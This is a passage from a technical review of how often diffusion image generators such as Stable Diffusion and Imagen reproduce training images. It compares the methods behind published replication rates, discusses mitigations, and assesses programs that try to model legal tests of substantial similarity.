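The researchers also counted how many near-duplicates the matched images had in the dataset, treating two images as near-duplicates if their score was above 0.95. A random training image appeared 11.6 times on average. Images that were the best match for some output, at any score, appeared 3.1 times, but those that matched an output with a score above 0.5 appeared 34.1 times.

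### Prompts from users

In May 2023, the same group addressed the problem of prompts in *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models* (Somepalli, Singla and colleagues, 2023). They ran 100,000 randomly chosen prompts from DiffusionDB, a public collection of prompts written by users of image generators, through Stable Diffusion 2.1. They then compared the outputs with about 400 million training images, which they estimated to be roughly 40% of the full set. Around 1,200 outputs, or 1.2%, scored above 0.5.

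Some prompts named the subject of the copied image, such as the actor Jake Gyllenhaal. Other prompts gave users no reason to expect a copy. One user asked for a flower made of fire on a black background, and the output closely matched a picture of orchids by an artist the prompt did not mention.

The researchers wrote only that the 1,200 pictures "may be duplicates", and they printed some that were not. A generated picture with a plain texture could score above 0.5 with an unrelated plain image. Similar styles and cartoon-like images also caused false matches, perhaps because Meta had trained SSCD mostly on real photographs. The researchers did not say how many of the 1,200 were false matches. If a quarter were, the rate would fall from 1.2% to 0.9%. They still thought 1.2% was probably too low, because their search was unlikely to find every match.

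The drop from 1.88% to 1.2% is too large to be a sampling accident, but it doesn't show that ordinary prompts cause less copying than LAION captions. The researchers changed three things at once, and the two figures don't show how much each change contributed. They used different prompts. They also used a different model, whose developers had removed many duplicates from its training data. And they searched about 33 times as many images, which tends to raise the rate, since adding images to a search can raise a picture's best score but never lower it.

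In the 2023 paper's other experiments, Somepalli and colleagues reported the score that the top 5% of a model's outputs exceed, instead of using a threshold. This score is convenient for comparing two models, but it doesn't show how many outputs are copies.

### Near-identical copies

Nasr and colleagues published their paper in January 2023, between the other two. They were mainly interested in privacy and wanted a definition of copying that few people would dispute. They call a training image extractable if someone who doesn't have the image can get the model to produce a picture within a small pixel distance of it:

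$$\ell_2(a,b) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}(a_i-b_i)^2} \;\le\; \delta$$

Here $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the two pictures' brightness values, from 0 to 1, for each of three colours at each pixel. Stable Diffusion's pictures are 512 pixels square, so $d$ is 786,432. The researchers set $\delta$ at 0.15.

A picture in which every value is off by 0.15 would just qualify. So would an otherwise perfect copy in which 2.25% of the area had changed from black to white, since $\sqrt{0.0225}=0.15$. But a picture that copies a sofa exactly would not qualify if the sofa fills a tenth of the frame and the values elsewhere typically differ by 0.3, because the distance would be about 0.28, far over the 0.15 limit. The definition also excludes new pictures of familiar people. When the researchers asked for a photograph of Barack Obama, they got a recognisable one, but the nearest training images were all more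 than 0.3 away.

Their search had four steps:

1. They looked for near-duplicates among the model's 160 million training images and took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated. Comparing every pair of images pixel by pixel would have taken too long, so they compared lists of 512 numbers from CLIP, a network that represents images and text in the same form.
2. They generated 500 pictures from each caption, or 175 million in total, at a fast setting that slightly reduces quality.
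3. They flagged a caption if at least 10 of its 500 pictures were nearly identical to one another. Since each picture started from different noise, such repetition is a sign of memorization. To avoid being misled by plain grey backgrounds, they divided each picture into 16 tiles and used the tiles that differed most.
4. They ranked the flagged pictures by how closely they repeated one another, and only then compared them with the training images.

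This yielded 94 training images at a distance of 0.15 or less. The researchers also inspected the 1,000 highest-ranked pictures by eye and reported "a further 13 (for a total of 109 images)". But 94 and 13 make 107, and the team later corrected the total, after the press had already reported 109. An Ars Technica article, which Slashdot reposted as *Stable Diffusion 'Memorizes' Some Images, Sparking Privacy Concerns*, gives 94 direct matches and 109 "perceptual near-matches", and calculates a rate of roughly 0.03% "in this particular scenario". The 109 near-matches include the 94 direct matches.

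The count of 94 includes only images that came back in at least 10 of the 500 pictures generated from their captions, or 2%. If a caption produces a copy 1% of the time, the chance of getting ten or more in 500 tries is only about 3%, so the researchers would usually have missed that image. The choice of test can change the count, as it did in Majhi and Bagchi's audit, where they certified 46 images instead of 36 when they used a statistic that picks up occasional copies.

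A pixel comparison can also miss a copy that is slightly shifted. Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, used a much faster method and found a similar number of exact copies, after removing false matches such as textures by hand. He shows images that are plainly copies but failed his test because they were cropped slightly differently.

Most of the images that Nasr and colleagues recovered had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training data. The main subject was a recognisable person in 58% of them, while 17% showed products for sale and 14% were logos or posters.

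About 35% of the recovered images carried an explicit copyright notice that did not permit free use. Another 61% had no notice of their own, though a general notice on the website might cover them. Copyright doesn't depend on a notice for works published in the United States since March 1989, so the share of recovered images under copyright could be much higher than 35%. Several images, like the Lotz portrait, had a Creative Commons licence that requires users to credit the source. The model can reproduce such images without the credit.

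### Imagen, unusual images and blue skies

The team repeated the procedure on Imagen, a private Google model with 2 billion weights, compared with Stable Diffusion's 890 million. They prompted it with the captions of the 1,000 most duplicated training images and recovered 23 of those images, or 2.3%. They considered this significantly higher than the rate for Stable Diffusion.

That comparison isn't quite fair, because the Imagen test used only the top 1,000 captions, while the Stable Diffusion test went down to the 350,000th, where images have fewer duplicates. If all 94 images recovered from Stable Diffusion had come from its top 1,000 captions, its rate for those captions would have been 9.4%, four times Imagen's.

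A test on unusual images gives better evidence of a difference between Imagen and Stable Diffusion. The researchers used CLIP embeddings to measure each training image's average distance to its 1,000 nearest neighbours, then picked out the most isolated images. They tried 500 of these on Imagen and recovered three, each of which appeared only once in the training data. They tried 10,000 on Stable Diffusion and recovered none. Because they tried more images on Stable Diffusion, the number tried can't explain why more images were recovered from Imagen.

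No memorized images were found among 10,000 that appeared only once in Stable Diffusion's training set, which is some reassurance for artists whose pictures were not duplicated there. The result is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.03% for such images, and a model can memorize an image that has no duplicates, as Imagen did.

The researchers also trained 16 small models on random halves of CIFAR-10 and generated about a million pictures. These models took no prompts, so there was no caption to indicate which training image a picture might have copied, and the researchers compared every picture with the whole collection. This is the test in which a limit of 0.05, a third of the one for Stable Diffusion, mostly flagged skies and landscapes. The relative distance that replaced it is

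$$\ell(\hat{x},x) = \frac{\ell_2(\hat{x},x)}{\alpha \cdot \text{mean of } \ell_2(\hat{x},y) \text{ over the } n \text{ nearest training images } y}$$

In this formula, $\hat{x}$ is the generated image and $x$ is its nearest training image. They used $\alpha=0.5$ and $n=50$, so the result is below 1 if the nearest image is less than half as far away as the average of the 50 nearest.

One generated picture with a blue sky was at a distance of 0.06 from its nearest training image, but many other training images of sky were about as close, so it did not count as a copy. A copy that did count was slightly further from its original, at 0.07, but almost every other training image was more than 0.2 away from it. Using this measure, the researchers recovered 1,280 different training images, about 2.6% of the 50,000 in CIFAR-10.

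### Why the percentages can't be compared

The table sets out what the researchers counted in each test.

| Model | Prompts | Training images compared | Measure and threshold | Numerator | Denominator | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 9,000 random LAION captions, one picture each | 12 million | SSCD above 0.5 | About 170 outputs | 9,000 outputs | 1.88% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 100,000 user prompts, one picture each | About 400 million | SSCD above 0.5 | About 1,200 outputs | 100,000 outputs | 1.2% |
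| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Captions of the 350,000 most duplicated images, 500 pictures each | The image belonging to the caption | Pixel distance of 0.15 or less | 94 training images | 350,000 captions | 0.027% |
| Same test, with inspection by eye | Same | Same | Pixel distance or human judgment | 107 training images (first printed as 109) | 350,000 captions | 0.031% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Captions of the 10,000 most unusual images | The image belonging to the caption | Same procedure | 0 training images | 10,000 captions | 0% |
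| Imagen | Captions of the 1,000 most duplicated images, 500 pictures each | The image belonging to the caption | Same procedure | 23 training images | 1,000 captions | 2.3% |
| Imagen | Captions of the 500 most unusual images | The image belonging to the caption | Same procedure | 3 training images | 500 captions | 0.6% |
| 16 small CIFAR-10 models | None; about a million pictures | 50,000 | Relative pixel distance | 1,280 training images | 50,000 training images | 2.6% |

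The 1.88% and 0.03% figures measure different things. The first, which comes from random captions, is about 60 times the second, even though Nasr and colleagues chose captions that were likely to cause copying and generated 500 images from each instead of one. Their figure is lower because they counted only near-identical copies of whole images, checked each generated image against the image belonging to its caption, and required repeated copying.

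Both kinds of figure can be right for the same model. Suppose a model is given 10,000 prompts. One always produces an exact copy of a portrait. Another 150 each have a 50% chance of producing a new room that contains a copied sofa, and the rest never produce copies. Researchers who generate one picture per prompt and have a perfect detector for copied objects will find about 76 copies, a rate of 0.76%. Researchers who generate 500 pictures per prompt and count only near-identical images will find one memorized image for the 10,000 prompts, a rate of 0.01%.

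Researchers have blurred the difference between the fraction of outputs that copy training images and the fraction of training images that a model reproduces. In their 2023 paper, Somepalli and colleagues summarised their earlier work as finding that 0.5–2% of generated images partly duplicate training data, and added that Nasr and colleagues' findings "mirrored" this. Reißinger, Li and colleagues (2025) work at the reinsurer Munich Re and a Munich university. Their paper *Safer Prompts* describes risk quantification as finding the fraction of training images that a model reproduces, but gives a fraction of outputs as its example, saying that about 2% of Stable Diffusion's outputs are highly similar to training images.

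Their own experiment shows how much the choice of prompts matters. They generated one picture from each of 5,000 random LAION captions with Stable Diffusion 2, and 67 pictures, or 1.3%, passed their threshold for similarity. They then generated 75 more pictures from each of those 67 captions, and 41% passed. Many researchers now start from prompts already known to trigger copying. *Spectral Signatures of Memorization Basins in Diffusion Trajectories (2026)*, for example, describes tests of Stable Diffusion 1.4 on 500 such prompts. The rate from such a test measures how well a remedy works on known cases, but it is a poor estimate of how often users will meet a copy.

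The 109 images that Nasr and colleagues identified are different training images, each of which the model reproduced many times, so dividing 109 by the 175 million pictures they generated (about 0.00006%) understates the rate of copying per output. Under the rule of 10 in 500, the 94 images found by pixel distance imply at least 940 copies among the outputs. If every picture from those 94 captions were a copy, there would be 47,000. The rate per output could therefore be anywhere from about 0.0005% to 0.027%, even for this one set of heavily duplicated captions. The researchers did not count copies that appeared fewer than ten times for a caption, which would add to either figure.

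## Why the rate changes with the model, the prompt and the definition

Published replication rates differ partly because some models copy more than others, and partly because researchers use different prompts and define a copy differently.

### Repeated images and specific captions

Repetition in the training data is the best-documented cause of copying. According to Webster, almost a third of the two billion images used to train the first version of Stable Diffusion are near-duplicates, and about 500 million are identical files. Most of the pictures that Carlini, Nasr and colleagues recovered had at least 100 near-duplicates, even though 100 copies make up only about one in a million of the training images. The researchers had looked specifically for duplicated pictures, so fewer copies may be enough to cause copying.

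Repetition alone doesn't predict which pictures a model will copy. Somepalli and colleagues (2023) searched 8 million LAION images and found about 50 pictures that each appeared at least 250 times. They prompted Stable Diffusion 1.4 with a sample of 40 captions for each picture. The model copied some of the pictures, but only those whose captions were similar to one another.

The researchers tested the effect of captions directly by training Stable Diffusion 2.1 further on a small set of photographs, with a different kind of caption each time. The model copied least when every photograph had the same caption, "An image", and most when each had its own description. Unique captions made of random words caused less copying than real descriptions. The researchers compare a specific caption to a key that retrieves one picture from the model's memory.

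They also repeated pictures on purpose. More repetition increased copying when the caption stayed the same. It slightly reduced copying when each picture had 20 different captions, though image quality was somewhat worse. *Mitigate Replication and Copying in Diffusion Models* (2023) reports that rewriting captions in more general terms cut a replication score from 0.662 to 0.449, with almost no change in quality.

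These results suggest that a film poster is at high risk of replication if websites always caption it with the film's title. A news photograph that appears just as often, but under hundreds of different headlines, should be at lower risk.

### Training length, model size and guidance

Longer training has much the same effect as repetition, because the model sees each picture more often. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) describes further training of Stable Diffusion 2.1, with 1,024 captioned images held back as a check. When the model's error on the held-back images stops following its error on the training images, that is a sign it has begun to memorize. The researchers compared 200 pictures generated around that point, after 8,192 training steps, with 200 generated after 262,144 steps. Similarity to the nearest training image doubled, and some of the later pictures scored above 0.5.

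The evidence on model size is weaker. Imagen has more than twice as many weights as Stable Diffusion and reproduced unusual images while Stable Diffusion did not, but the two models also differ in design and training data. To isolate the effect of size, someone would have to train large and small versions of one model on the same images.

*How Diffusion Models Memorize* offers a mathematical explanation that fits these findings. If a model's training error on one captioned picture is low enough, the caption lets it predict the whole picture from pure noise at the first step. A feature called guidance then strengthens the effect. At each step, the program makes one prediction with the prompt, $\hat{x}_c$, and one without it, $\hat{x}_\emptyset$, and exaggerates the difference by a factor $g$:

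$$\hat{x}_g = g\,\hat{x}_c + (1-g)\,\hat{x}_\emptyset$$

At the start, the prediction without a prompt is close to $\mu$, the average of all the training images. If the prediction with the prompt is already the memorized picture $x^*$, then

$$\hat{x}_g \approx \mu + g\,(x^* - \mu)$$

With the common setting $g=7.5$, the program moves from the average in the direction of the memorized picture, but 7.5 times as far. The next step starts from an image that already points strongly towards $x^*$. The proof assumes idealised predictions, but repetition, long training and distinctive captions should all reduce the error on a particular picture, so the theory gives a common mechanism for their effects.

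The rate also depends on guidance, a setting that many users can change. Zhao, Triantafillou and Triantafillou (2026), in *You Don't Need All That Attention*, tested prompts known to trigger copying. At the usual guidance of 7.5, the average SSCD score between output and original was between 0.735 and 0.875, depending on the model and the kind of copying. At a guidance of 1, the average was 0.571, but the pictures were worse.

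### Template copies and deduplication

Developers can remove repeated images before training (deduplication). This prevents most exact copies but is less effective against what Webster calls template copies, in which the model reproduces a training image except in a fixed area where details vary.

Webster's main example comes from a carpet retailer whose website repeatedly showed the same furnished room, changing only the colour of the carpet. A model trained on these pictures can reproduce the room with any of the carpets, so the output may not match the training image paired with the prompt. To detect such copies, Webster searched all of LAION for the closest image, masked the part that varied and compared the rest. Deduplication software can also miss these pictures because it may treat each carpet colour as a new image.

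Webster counted the copies he could extract from several models:

| Model | Deduplicated training data | Exact copies of the caption's own image | Exact copies of another image | Template copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | No | 71 | 37 | 45 |
| Realistic Vision (based on Stable Diffusion 1) | No | 90 | 15 | 32 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | Yes | 4 | 0 | 21 |
| DeepFloyd IF | Yes | 2 | 0 | 15 |
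| Midjourney v4 | Unknown | 2 | 5 | 8 |

Webster found 96% fewer exact copies and 53% fewer template copies from Stable Diffusion 2 than from Stable Diffusion 1. Template copies' share of the combined total rose from 29% to 84%. (He writes that he found no exact copies from Stable Diffusion 2, but his table lists four.) The counts can't be converted into comparable rates, because he searched some models more thoroughly than others. For DeepFloyd IF and Midjourney, he only reused prompts selected on Stable Diffusion 1, and he entered about 100 of them into Midjourney by hand.

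Kim and No (2026), in *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings*, doubt that deduplication explains the improvement. Stable Diffusion 1 converts each prompt into 77 lists of numbers, one for each word or part of a word. When a prompt is short, it fills the remaining places by repeating an end-of-text marker. The list for this marker summarises the whole prompt, so the model receives the same summary dozens of times. All the memorized prompts that earlier researchers had reported used fewer than 40 of the 77 places.

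Kim and No tested 458 prompts that reliably produced copies. When they blanked out the words and kept the summaries, the new picture still looked much like the original output, with an average SSCD score of 0.42. The score fell to 0.07 when they instead blanked out the filler and kept the words. They argue that Stable Diffusion 2.1 makes almost no exact copies mainly because it uses a different text encoder with neutral filler.

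The experiment shows that the filler helps Stable Diffusion 1 retrieve pictures it has already memorized. But the developers of Stable Diffusion 2.1 changed the filler and deduplicated the training data at the same time, so we can't tell from the experiment whether that model would have made so few copies without deduplication.

### Copying in part of a picture

Template copies vary in how much they matter. A model might repeat a plain backdrop behind a new subject, or repeat the subject on a new backdrop. Di, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Foreground-Background Memorization in Diffusion Models*, separate these cases with a method they call Foreground Background Memorization. A program divides each picture into foreground and background, then compares it with a training image in order:

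1. If the whole pictures are similar enough, the output is a verbatim copy.
2. If they aren't but the foregrounds are, it is a foreground copy.
3. If only the backgrounds are similar enough, it is a background copy.
4. Otherwise the program does not count it as memorized.

The similarity measure, MS-SSIM, compares brightness, contrast and structure at several levels of detail. Di and colleagues chose it after labelling 1,500 generated pictures by hand. With fixed thresholds, it distinguished verbatim from template copies with 91% accuracy, compared with 83% for SSCD. They found that SSCD could give a nearly identical picture a low score because one small region differed.

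However, SSCD ranked template copies above uncopied pictures more reliably than MS-SSIM did. With a well-chosen threshold, it could find 99% of the copies while wrongly flagging only 1% of the uncopied pictures. Its accuracy on the same task was only 66% with the usual thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7, which were poorly suited to separating the two groups.

The regional method revealed that one prompt can produce copies of many training images, which a single score for each prompt had hidden. When Di and colleagues generated 20 pictures per prompt, the pictures from some prompts matched several training images, and those from one prompt matched 17. That case would add one to a count of memorized prompts but 17 to a count of memorized images.

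They also tested methods that alter a model's weights to stop it copying. Most eliminated over 90% of verbatim copies and greatly reduced background copies, but many foreground copies remained, which measuring only verbatim copying would not have shown.

Di and colleagues consider foreground copying more harmful. That is often right, but the distinction between foreground and background doesn't match the legal one between protected and unprotected material. The foreground may be a plain mug that the photographer has no rights in, and the background may contain someone's painting, as in *Ringgold*.

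### A detector trained on generated copies

SSCD learned to detect cropped and blurred copies. A diffusion model's copies look different because the model may redraw an object from a new angle or in a new position. *Image Copy Detection for Diffusion Models* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) presents a detector for such copies, built as part of the ICDiff project.

The researchers began with 40,000 pairs, each with a picture from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and a LAION image whose title resembled the prompt. Ten trained people rated each pair from 0 (no replication) to 5 (total replication) and voted on the difficult ones. The researchers used 90% of the pairs to train a network that estimates the probability of each of the six ratings and chooses the most likely one. During training, neighbouring ratings received partial credit, so a pair rated 3 also counted partly as a 2 or a 4.

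On the remaining pairs, the network's ratings correlated with the human ratings at 0.56, while SSCD's scores correlated with them at 0.29. The network had an advantage because it was trained on the same kind of pairs, but SSCD also did badly on pairs with the highest rating. For 100 such pairs from Stable Diffusion 1.5, its average score was 0.12, so a threshold of 0.5 would have missed most of them.

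Wang and colleagues then compared the output of six image generators with 12 million LAION images and counted a rating of 4 or 5 as replication. The rates were 20.21% for Midjourney, 18.89% for Microsoft's Bing image creator, 17.70% for OpenAI's DALL·E 2, 17.52% for DeepFloyd IF, 16.24% for GLIDE and 10.91% for SDXL, a larger successor to the early versions of Stable Diffusion.

These rates are about ten times those that Somepalli and colleagues found with SSCD. ICDiff counts much looser resemblances, so the difference is not evidence that the newer models copy ten times as often. One of its matches pairs a full-length picture of the film character Groot with an image that shows only his face. Another pairs two pictures of Easter Island statues in different positions. The Groot match might matter in a copyright case, but the statue pictures may share nothing that is under copyright.

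The researchers also compared every model's output with the same 12 million images, whatever its developers had trained it on. A match therefore doesn't prove copying in fact. The researchers show some false matches based on common things such as grass, helmets and buildings, but don't say how often these occurred.

Even a very low error rate could matter in a search this large. Suppose the detector wrongly matches two unrelated images once in 100 million comparisons, and that the errors are independent. The chance of at least one false match for a generated picture would be

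$$1-(1-10^{-8})^{12{,}000{,}000} \approx 11\%$$

That would be enough to produce all of SDXL's rate without any copying. The detector's real error rate for such a search is unknown, so the ranking of the six models is more informative than the percentages. Even the ranking is uncertain, because the Midjourney and DALL·E 2 pictures were made with their users' own prompts, while the other models' pictures were made with a shared collection of prompts.

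### Where researchers draw the line

The human ratings in ICDiff show how much a threshold can change a count. Of the 40,000 pairs, 7% had a rating of 5. Lowering the threshold to 4 more than tripled the share, to 25%, and lowering it to 3 doubled that to 50%. These percentages are not rates for Stable Diffusion, because the researchers had chosen pairs that were likely to match.

Kim and No use an SSCD threshold of 0.5, while *How Diffusion Models Memorize* uses 0.7. Di and colleagues follow earlier work in using both, with 0.7 for verbatim copies and 0.5 for template copies. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 can lower the count but not raise it. A researcher would therefore choose 0.7 to avoid exaggerating the problem, or 0.5 to avoid exaggerating the success of a remedy.

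Thresholds for different detectors can't be compared. In *Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-Image Diffusion*, Chen, Vice and colleagues (2026) set a threshold of 0.938 on their own score, which combines local detail, general content and texture. Their detector also counts some similarities of style as copies, which copyright law doesn't do.

Researchers also have to decide how often a prompt must produce a copy to be counted. *How Diffusion Models Memorize* counts a prompt if at least one of 20 pictures is a copy. Kim and No required all ten pictures to be copies for the prompts they added to their test set. A prompt that produces a copy half the time would almost certainly count under the first rule but would have about a 0.1% chance of counting under the second.

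These choices affect even the standard test set, Webster's 500 prompts for Stable Diffusion 1. Many researchers describe all 500 as memorized, but Webster labelled 345 as producing some kind of copy, and Kim and No found that only 86 were labelled as exact copies of the image paired with the caption.

Ma, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Could It Be Generated?*, propose a stricter definition. A training image is memorized only if some prompt makes the model produce the same picture, apart from imperceptible differences, with significant probability. This excludes template copies, partial copies and changes of viewpoint. They argue that the probability condition is needed because a determined researcher can find inputs that make a model produce any image, so without it every picture in the world might count as memorized.

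### How far mitigation lowers the scores

Many recent remedies change how the model generates pictures without changing its weights. Kim and No replaced the filler in short prompts with exclamation marks and blanked out the remaining end-of-text summary. On their 458 prompts, the average SSCD score between the new picture and the original copy fell to 0.08. Pictures from ordinary prompts lost almost no quality.

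Zhao and colleagues' method detects words or markers in the prompt that receive unusually strong attention from the network. It weakens their influence, then steers each step towards the resulting prediction and away from the ordinary one. Zhao and colleagues tested it on prompts whose outputs originally scored above 0.7. The table gives average SSCD scores with the method set first to minimise copying and then to follow the prompt as closely as possible.

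| Model and kind of copy | No mitigation | Set to minimise copying | Set to follow the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, verbatim | 0.875 | 0.079 | 0.206 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, template | 0.776 | 0.517 | 0.667 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0, template | 0.735 | 0.193 | 0.558 |

The method works well against verbatim copies. For template copies from Stable Diffusion 1.4, the average stays above 0.5 even at the strongest setting, so a typical output would still count as replication in many studies.

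An average score also doesn't measure the share of outputs that are copies. If 5% of the outputs were still copies with a score of 0.9 and the rest scored 0.04, a developer could report an average of about 0.08.

Comparisons between methods for reducing copying depend heavily on the test. Zhao and colleagues report an average score of 0.115 for an earlier method by Yuxin Wen and others, used against verbatim copying in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Kim and No report 0.51 for the same method and model. The two teams used different prompts, and Zhao and colleagues picked the setting of each method that gave the lowest score.

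### Rates for current models

There appears to be no published rate for SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX (another widely used image generator), recent versions of Midjourney or any current video model that can be meaningfully compared with the early rates for Stable Diffusion. The ICDiff figures for SDXL and an older Midjourney come closest to being comparable, but they use a much looser definition of replication.

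Researchers have few prompts known to trigger copying in newer models. *Steering Away from Memorization* (2026) describes a workaround for SDXL, which was to train it further on 51 of Webster's captioned pictures so that it would have something to copy. This is useful for testing a remedy but does not measure how often the original SDXL copies. Kim and No wrote that nobody had yet systematically examined Stable Diffusion 3 or FLUX for memorization.

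Some researchers have tried the old prompts on Stable Diffusion 3. Zhao and colleagues found that only 39 of the 500 prompts scored above 0.3, which is well below the usual threshold for a copy. Di and colleagues also saw little copying. Chen and colleagues say near-duplicates are rare in modern models and hard to produce, and they could include only about 25 in a test set of 1,200 pairs.

This suggests that newer models make fewer exact copies of the pictures that Stable Diffusion 1 memorized. But Di and colleagues acknowledge that Stable Diffusion 3 may have memorized other pictures, which the old prompts would not reveal. According to *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts*, ordinary-looking prompts can produce template copies, and someone looking for them needs little or no access to the training data.

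### Recognisable characters without a near-duplicate

A model can have a low rate of near-duplicates and still produce many pictures of protected characters. In *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them*, He, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested whether image and video generators would produce well-known characters. They judged each output by whether the character was recognisable, without requiring a match to any particular training image.

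The generators often produced a character even when the prompt didn't name it. The words "videogame, plumber" consistently produced Nintendo's Mario, so a user could get a protected character by accident. A picture of Mario in a new pose might have a low SSCD score with every training image, but copyright can protect the character separately from any one picture.

The study also tested ways to prevent this. Some services, including OpenAI's DALL·E, rewrite a user's prompt before it reaches the model. The study found that rewriting was not enough by itself, because a description without the character's name can still lead the model to generate the character. Rewriting worked better when combined with a negative prompt, which tells the model what to avoid.

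## Programs that try to apply the legal test

A replication detector measures how closely a generated picture matches another image, not whether the match is unlawful. Some computer scientists have tried to address the legal question with methods, modelled on the tests that courts use, that score a pair of works for substantial similarity. All of these methods assume that copying in fact has occurred.

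### Similarity as description length

*Formalizing Human Ingenuity* (Scheffler, Tromer and Varia, 2022) turns the comparison of two works into a contest between plaintiff and defendant. The parties first agree on the material anyone may use, which consists of the unprotected parts of both works and any other relevant works. Each side then writes a program that outputs the defendant's work. The plaintiff's program may read her whole work, while the defendant's may read only the free material. If the plaintiff can write a much shorter program, the defendant's work probably depends on protected expression in hers.

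The cost of a program $M$ that finishes in $t$ steps is its length in bits plus a charge for running time:

$$C(M) = |M| + \lceil \log_2 t \rceil$$

The charge discourages short programs that simply try every possible output. A program that runs for a million steps pays 20 bits. If $P$ is the plaintiff's program and $R$ the defendant's, then

$$\text{similarity} = C(R) - C(P)$$

This small example uses invented numbers and is based on the 1971 case about jewelled pins that Scheffler and colleagues discuss. Two companies sell identical bee-shaped pins, each set with 19 stones, and anyone may use the shape of a bee. If each stone can be one of four colours and the designer followed no pattern, each stone takes two bits to specify, so the defendant's program needs 38 bits. The plaintiff's program only has to copy the colours from her pin, which might take 6 bits. The similarity is the difference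 between the two, 32 bits.

If all the stones are instead white and sit in rows because that is how they fit on a bee, the defendant can write "fill the body with white stones" in perhaps 10 bits, and the similarity falls to 4. The two pins are identical in both versions, so a pixel distance would be zero both times. The definition distinguishes the two cases, as courts do under the principle of merger, which applies when an idea allows only a few forms of expression.

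The definition suits pictures less well. In every case Scheffler and colleagues worked through, the programs had to reproduce the defendant's work exactly. A digital picture contains millions of bits of fine detail, and a redrawn copy shares little of that detail with its source. The definition also allows for programs that produce a work "comparable" to the defendant's, but then someone has to decide what counts as comparable, which is close to the court's original question. Program length is also a poor measure of creativity. A random scatter of coloured stones takes more bits to describe than a striking design that follows a simple rule.

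Scheffler and colleagues leave the cut-off to the courts. They applied the definition by hand to six past decisions and reached the courts' result each time. But the defendant had won on the disputed question in all six, so a definition that always returned zero would have matched the courts too. They also relied on the courts' own findings. In the software case *Altai*, they started from the ruling that everything in the rewritten program was either free to use or different from the plaintiff's code, which leads directly to a score near zero.

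### Two scores for two tests

Shi, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *RLCP*, based a score for images on the Ninth Circuit's extrinsic and intrinsic tests. For the extrinsic test, they use CLIP to turn each picture into a list of numbers and take the average squared difference, $d_{\text{sem}}$. For the intrinsic test, they use LPIPS, a measure of perceptual distance that compares the features a neural network finds at each position in the two pictures. With $d_{\text{perc}}$ for that distance, the combined score is

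$$\text{CL} = \alpha\,\frac{1}{1+d_{\text{sem}}} + \beta\,\frac{1-d_{\text{perc}}}{1+d_{\text{perc}}}$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights.

CLIP and LPIPS scores only loosely resemble the legal tests. CLIP responds strongly to what a picture shows, so two photos of a heron on a shopping trolley, taken independently, would get a high semantic score, even though a court applying the extrinsic test would disregard that shared idea. LPIPS compares the same position in both pictures, so moving the heron to the other side of the frame would increase the distance even if jurors thought the pictures had the same feel.

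Adding the scores also lets a high score on one test make up for a low score on the other, even though a plaintiff has to pass both. With equal weights, a pair that scores 1.0 and 0.2 gets the same total as a pair that scores 0.6 on both.

Shi and colleagues use the score as a penalty, so they don't need a threshold. They trained SDXL further with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for low-scoring pictures. The average score fell from 55% to 28% for paintings and from 70% to 21% for cartoon characters, with some loss of image quality. These results show that the model learned to lower the score, but not whether its pictures would infringe less often, because the score was both the training target and the main measure of success. The paintings they treated as copyrighted were also all by Van Gogh, who died in 1890 and whose work is in the public domain.

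### A debate between models

Some of the same researchers later built a more elaborate system. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *CopyJudge*, follow the order of the abstraction-filtration-comparison test, with several copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts images as well as text, doing the work:

1. **Abstraction.** One model describes both pictures in words, covering composition, themes, colours, textures and any distinctive elements.
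2. **Filtration.** Another model reads the descriptions and removes whatever it classes as unprotected, such as generic concepts, common patterns, functional features and public-domain material.
3. **Comparison.** Three models each give the pair a score from 0 to 1, with a level of confidence and a reason. They then read one another's answers and may change their scores. The debate ends when the scores are close together, or after five rounds.
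4. **Decision.** A final model combines the scores and reasons into a single score. The pair counts as infringing if this exceeds a threshold, $\gamma$.

In *Altai*, the court compared only what was left after filtration. The debating models in CopyJudge receive the complete pictures as well as the filtered descriptions, so unprotected elements can still affect their scores. In one published example, which shows two colourful streets, the final model's explanation was that such a common scene made infringement less likely, but its score was equivalent to 4 out of 5, compared with 1 from a human labeller.

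The models also receive 18 example pairs with human ratings, three for each of the six levels in ICDiff. The ratings cover copied content of any kind, protected or not. Liu and colleagues used 200 pairs to test how much each part contributed. A single model with no extra steps matched the human labels 73.7% of the time. Adding only abstraction and filtration, the two steps borrowed from the courts, raised this to 76.5%, and so did adding only the example pairs, which have no legal content. The full system reached 78.5%.

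To set the threshold, Liu and colleagues tried a range of values and kept the one with the best F1 score. F1 combines recall, the share of infringing pairs that a program finds, with precision, the share of the pairs it flags that are infringing. They don't report the value they chose or mention using a separate set of pairs to choose it.

### Copying in one region

In *AMCR*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2025) try to catch partial copying, such as a logo in one corner of a picture. Their system first uses a language model to split the prompt into parts such as subject, clothing and style, and to replace phrases that are close to entries on a list of protected characters, trademarks and their typical features. For example, a "cheerful plumber" in a red cap and blue overalls becomes a "smiling technician" in neutral colours.

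To compare pictures, the program follows the generated picture and the plaintiff's picture through the same denoising steps. At each step it looks at the model's attention maps, which show the parts of the generated picture most closely linked to words in the prompt. It summarises those parts as a list of numbers, $g$, and compares this with each small patch $u_j$ of the plaintiff's picture:

$$S = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_j \exp\big(\beta\cos(g,u_j)\big)$$

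When $\beta$ is large, $S$ depends mostly on the best-matching patch. A final stage trains the generator further to reduce $S$ while keeping its pictures sharp and faithful to the prompt.

No stage of AMCR separates ideas from expression. If a user asks for a white mug, the attention map will probably highlight the mug, so AMCR could focus on the least protected part of the picture.

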